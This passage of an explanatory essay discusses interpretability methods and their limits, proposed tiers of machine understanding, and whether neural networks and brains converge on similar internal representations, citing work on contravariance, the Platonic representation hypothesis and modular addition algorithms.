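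Anthropic also invited other researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that most are not. They think more evidence is needed to show that these representations form a single workspace. This seems right, because the successful exchanges of "France" and of "spider" show that each representation is widely usable, but not that the two compete for space or depend on the same machinery. In the same commentary, Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, reports that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so the main result is not unique to Claude.

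### Limits of the methods

The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words that a researcher has to put together. The lens also produces a list without grammar, so if the list contains "dog", "man" and "bites", a researcher can't tell from it who bites whom, although the model may represent this in some other way. Some lists make no sense, including almost all of those from the first third of the layers. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations, but also to produce many false positives.

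Interventions have weaknesses too. Removing a direction may disturb other information that overlaps with it, so a drop in performance doesn't always mean the model needed the concept. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions. And when replacing one small number with another has no effect, the model may not be using that number, or the researchers may have found the wrong direction for it.

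Tracing a whole computation is harder still. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude does addition using a simplified substitute for parts of the network. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other methods describe activations in whole sentences, so they can express relations between concepts that the Jacobian lens can't. But Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods need far more resources and may describe things that aren't in the activations.

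Researchers have good evidence about particular steps in particular tasks, but no complete account of how a large model answers an ordinary question. Failing to find a representation in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Three tiers of understanding

Even with a complete description of a model's process, researchers would still have to decide which parts of it amount to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz propose three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a description of it in French. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it also represents how things are related or how they change, as the Othello network does. It has principled understanding if it has replaced many separate facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

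| Finding | What it would support | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge direction | Conceptual understanding | The change was far outside the normal range |
| Othello board | Understanding of a changing state | The board is small, and the network doesn't always rely on it |
| Exchanging France for China | Concepts linked to facts | It failed for many other concepts |
| Adding on a loop of 113 | Principled understanding | The network can do nothing else |
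| 36 + 59 | Principled understanding of addition, in part | Researchers traced only some of the process |
| Orbits | Good predictions without Newton's law | The network may use another principle |

The tiers are useful because one model can reach different tiers in different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorised phrases and crude shortcuts. It would therefore be a mistake to ask whether a model understands in general, because the answer may differ between poetry and subtraction.

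But it matters whether these tiers have support apart from the findings they classify. The general idea behind them does, from philosophers who didn't have neural networks in mind. Wittgenstein wrote of understanding as "seeing connections", and many later philosophers have held that someone who understands a subject grasps how its parts fit together. The tiers themselves follow the findings much more closely, since researchers had already found directions for concepts, links between them, and circuits that carry out procedures.

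Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network that adds on a loop meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, the highest tier, because its procedure is correct, compact and general. But a pocket calculator's procedure has the same qualities, and hardly anyone thinks a calculator understands. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its procedure, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But a new machine given a copy of the network's final weights would work in exactly the same way without having learned anything.

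The network also reaches the third tier without much of the first two. It does nothing with numbers except add them on one loop. A pupil who understands this kind of addition can use it to work out what day of the week it will be in 100 days, notice that adding 113 changes nothing, and explain why. Several philosophers whom Beckmann and Queloz cite regard such abilities as part of grasping a principle. Getting every sum right shows that the network has a general rule for sums, but not that it can use the rule for anything else.

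We would have a better reason to call something principled "understanding" if it predicted success beyond the original task. Vafa and colleagues ran this kind of test on orbits. Researchers could do the same for addition by briefly training the network on a few subtractions and checking whether it learned to subtract faster than a network that had only memorised its sums.

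## Do systems that succeed at the same tasks become alike inside?

Researchers can look inside only some of the systems they want to compare, so it would help if success at a task narrowed down which process a system uses. Suppose twenty processes can solve an easy problem, all equally likely to arise, and a person uses one of them. A machine that also solves the problem has a 1 in 20 chance of using the person's process. If only two of the twenty can solve a harder problem, and the person's is one of them, a machine that solves it has a 1 in 2 chance. Similar outputs on hard tasks would then be much better evidence of a similar process than similar outputs on easy ones.

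### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more likely any two solutions are to resemble each other. They call this the contravariance principle. Telling a circle from a square on a plain grey background is easy, and a network could do it by looking for corners, measuring the shape's width near the top, or checking whether one particular dot is dark. None of these methods works for a hard task, such as sorting photographs into a thousand kinds of object, seen from any angle and in any light. A network that succeeds at that may need something like the stages of processing in the brain's visual areas.

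The claim about numbers is true almost by definition. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second, so the harder task can't have more solutions. But the remaining solutions needn't be alike. The last two of the twenty processes might differ from each other as much as any two of the eighteen that failed.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the principle for certain artificial networks. They distinguish a loose match, in which a linear formula converts one network's activations into the other's, from a strict match between individual units. If two networks match loosely at two neighbouring layers, then at the earlier layer the share of units that match strictly is at least

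m / d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number with which it could do its part of the task. If a task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80 per cent of them must match. In a layer of 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 8 per cent. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for hard tasks and networks with no units to spare, a loose match at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones.

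These are strong results, but they apply to networks with similar sequences of layers and as few units as the task allows. Brains aren't built from such layers, and a large language model has far more units than it needs for any single task.

### Measuring similarity

The fifth number in one network's vector usually has nothing to do with the fifth number in another's. Researchers therefore often compare how each network arranges the same items. Suppose two networks place six words on a line:

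| | dog | cat | rose | tulip | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 21 |
| Second network | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 5 | 6 |

A nearest-neighbour measure checks whether each word has the same closest neighbour in both networks. All six words do, so the score is 100 per cent. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between all pairs of words. The distance from "dog" to "rose" is 5 in the first network but 20 in the second, and the correlation between the two sets of 15 distances is about −0.08, or almost none. Both networks place "dog" near "cat", but they differ on whether animals are closer to plants or to vehicles. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, is another common measure of overall arrangement. Shah and colleagues point out that such scores also depend on choices like which layer researchers examine.

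### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" both reflect the same world, so a vision model and a language model should represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve. Huh and colleagues reported that the similarity did increase with capability.

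*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes some of this increase to how similarity was measured. More capable models tend to have longer vectors, and the CKA score that two unrelated networks get by chance rises with vector length. More capable models also tend to have more layers. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score, two 12-layer networks have 144 chances of a lucky match and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled items produced.

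They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Better models are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but there was little evidence that they are more alike in their overall arrangement. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

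The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over many layers can make an increase in overall similarity disappear, so they consider the original hypothesis still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since one compares which items are neighbours and another compares how far apart items are.

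Even a perfect score would leave a philosophical question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar arrangements may reflect accidental correlations, and that a better version of the hypothesis would be about how networks use their states in tasks. For the same reason, Yetman denies that a map represents the printer's ink.

Similar representations also don't guarantee similar reasoning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were similar in the layers before a model settles on an answer (average CKA 0.88), but much less so in the layers after (0.27). Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in questions similarly but then process them differently. Part of the drop may instead occur because the last layers prepare scores for each model's own vocabulary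 of tokens.

The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.90) than on problems that most of them solved (0.83). This doesn't contradict Cao and Yamins, whose contravariance principle is about systems that succeed. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.89 for problems that most models solved and 0.76 for those that most failed. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, which fits the principle, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

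Usama and Chang found that untrained models, with random parameters, were more alike (0.86) than trained ones (0.61). They infer that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. Chance may also have raised the scores, because each group had only about 200 problems while the vectors contain more than a thousand numbers.

### Predicting brain activity from models

To compare a language model with a brain, researchers record brain activity in people reading sentences and give the model the same sentences. For each small region of the brain, they look for weights that turn the model's activations into the recorded activity. With 4,000 activations and 200 sentences, some set of weights will fit almost any recording, so the researchers test the weights on sentences they didn't use to find them.

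Yamins and Nayebi report that models that perform better at their tasks generally predict brain activity better. This holds for vision models and visual areas, and for language models and the brain's language areas. In vision, a network's early layers best predict the early visual areas, and its later layers best predict the later areas. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the large number of activations can't explain this ordering. They list similar results for hearing, touch and movement, but mention a study of language as a possible exception. They also note that untrained networks often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

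*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses these comparisons to test the Platonic hypothesis. If larger size, greater competence, more training, and learning from images as well as text all push models towards one representation of reality, and brains have that representation too, then each factor should improve the match with brains.

In 2023, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues objected that a vision model can predict brain activity well and still use a different process. In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape and the texture of its coat go together, so a network that relies on texture can predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape. To separate the two, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks tended to label it "elephant", while people said "cat". Bowers and his colleagues argue that models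 with high scores on brain benchmarks fail to reproduce many findings from experiments of this kind. The ordering of layers doesn't fully answer this objection, because a network that relies on texture might also build complex features out of simple ones.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known evidence against convergence comes from networks that add numbers on a loop (modular addition), like the one Nanda and colleagues studied. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on the same sums, using a loop of 59 numbers, and reported two different algorithms.

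A 12-hour clock face is enough to explain both algorithms. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. The Clock algorithm gets this answer by adding angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is 300 degrees and 3 is 90 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between 10 and 3, which is inside the clock face. It lies on the line through the centre that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Almost every pair that adds up to 1, such as 12 and 1 or 11 and 2, has its midpoint on this line and no other. For pairs that add up to 2, the line runs from 1 to 7. A network can therefore get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is on, as if the face were a sliced pizza.

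This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, which lies on every line, but the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Networks compensate by using several circles, in which different numbers are opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and with three it was 91 per cent. A Clock network with three circles still got everything right.

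A small change in design affected which algorithm the networks learned. Networks that could learn where to direct their attention tended to use the Clock, while those that had to give both numbers equal weight tended to use the Pizza. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and so gave the same answers, but their confidence differed, because a Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on its circles.

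Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different the networks are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined more than 700 trained networks and found midpoints in both kinds, including in one that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock. They conclude that the pure Clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise naturally.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, however they combine the two numbers. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates.

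Measurements can settle whether networks ever add angles. If two networks combine their inputs differently but narrow down the answer in the same way, whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how finely we describe what they do, as it did for Anna and Ben's fractions.

### One picture, two networks

A cleaner example of systems with the same outputs but different insides comes from drawing. On a website called Picbreeder, visitors chose pictures they liked, and the software bred new ones by changing the small networks that drew them. Each network takes a point's position and returns its colour. A single picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, which nobody could produce for a language model.

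In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and trained another network in the usual way to draw the same skull. Because each internal unit has a value at every point in the image, the researchers could display the units as pictures and see how each network built up the skull. The Picbreeder network was close to what they call a unified and factored representation, which handles each feature once and keeps separate features apart. The trained network's representation was fractured, with the same information split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, so that changing one feature disturbs others. The researchers compare this to software in which a programmer has copied the same procedure into many files.

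*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar pair of networks that draw a butterfly. The pictures are nearly identical, but the trained network's internal patterns are asymmetric and don't correspond to the butterfly's main parts.

Researchers can see the difference by changing the weights. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), small changes to a Picbreeder network tend to produce meaningful variations of the picture, while similar changes to a trained network produce incoherent ones. For example, one change might widen both wings of a butterfly in a tidy network but smear part of a single wing in a fractured one. Two systems that agree on every input can therefore differ in what they could easily learn next.

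These results fit the contravariance principle better than they may seem to. Drawing one picture is an easy task that leaves a network a lot of freedom in how to do it. Picbreeder's visitors also kept breeding from networks whose offspring looked interesting, which favours tidy networks. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models are fractured too.

### Checking for a shared method without naming it

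Comparing algorithms normally requires someone to work out each one first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that avoids this step. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task, then check whether each variant's activations are closer to the original's or to a second network's. If the two networks work in the same way, the original should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the original is always closer, the score is 0.

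They tried this on a task whose algorithms they knew: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six solutions by hand. Four sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, while two look for duplicates. Each solution had 100 variants, all at least 96 per cent accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting solutions and the duplicate-finding ones. The 0.43 makes sense because the four sorting solutions sort in different ways.

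Sun and Toneva then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 when comparing models within the two families, but only 0.13 when comparing models from different families. Earlier researchers had traced the steps in these models by hand and also found that the families differ. Models can evidently learn to complete the same sentences in more than one way.

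The test can't yet compare a language model with a person. It requires researchers to know which parts of each system are irrelevant to the task and to alter them, and nobody can do that with a human brain.

### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Linguists disagree about whether to expect language models and people to converge. Futrell and Mahowald, two linguists who think models can teach their field a great deal, reply to 25 commentaries in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). One critic, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading every text ever written, and sees no reason to expect their internal mechanisms to correspond to those in people. Nair and Phillips similarly warn that matching what people do with language doesn't show how people process a sentence step by step.

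Resnik doubts that the contravariance principle applies to language, because part of what makes language hard is that it breaks down into very different subproblems. If there were five subproblems with three solutions each, and the solutions could be combined freely, there would be 3^5 = 243 ways to handle language. But if the solutions constrain one another, only a few combinations may work. Futrell and Mahowald believe that researchers have exaggerated the divisions between subproblems, and cite evidence that people use grammar, meaning and context together as they read. The disagreement is therefore partly about human psychology, so studying language models alone can't resolve it.

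Resnik also points out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists who could examine a shark would still learn a lot, including what catching prey requires. This is a good reason to study language models, but in giving it they concede that two systems can do a demanding job by different means.

### Shared tasks and shared texts

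Networks are more likely to converge when each has to do many tasks, because a trick that works for one task may interfere with another. The effect of size is less clear, because larger networks can manage harder tasks but can also solve the same task in more ways. Training that penalises large weights reduces the number of possible solutions, as it did for Nanda's network.

Networks can also be alike because they learned from the same data. Biologists distinguish features that evolved separately, such as the wings of birds and bats, from features that two species inherited from a common ancestor. Only the first kind is evidence that a problem has few solutions. Most language models learn from many of the same web pages and books, which are something like a common ancestor. Models in the GPT-2 family share both their training text and their design, so their similar way of choosing "Mary"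 doesn't show that the task required it.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. Most people think of tomatoes as vegetables, though botanists classify them as fruit. If a language model puts tomatoes near carrots, it may have learned this from people's writing. A system that learned about plants from their DNA might not put the two together.

Shared text can't explain all of the similarity, because some of the vision models that Gröger and colleagues tested learned from pictures without captions, yet increasingly matched language models in which items they placed close together. But people chose what to photograph, and they tend to photograph the things they write about. Nanda's reproduction of the J-space findings in a model from another company is also suggestive, but both models had learned from human text. A better test would be to train networks on separate sources, such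 as texts in unrelated languages about different subjects, and see whether they still become alike.

The cause of a resemblance matters because it determines which other systems should share it. If two language models are alike inside because they were trained on the same text, the resemblance is real, but we can infer little from it about a Martian who has never read that text. If they are alike because few internal processes can produce good speech, a Martian who speaks well is probably like them too.
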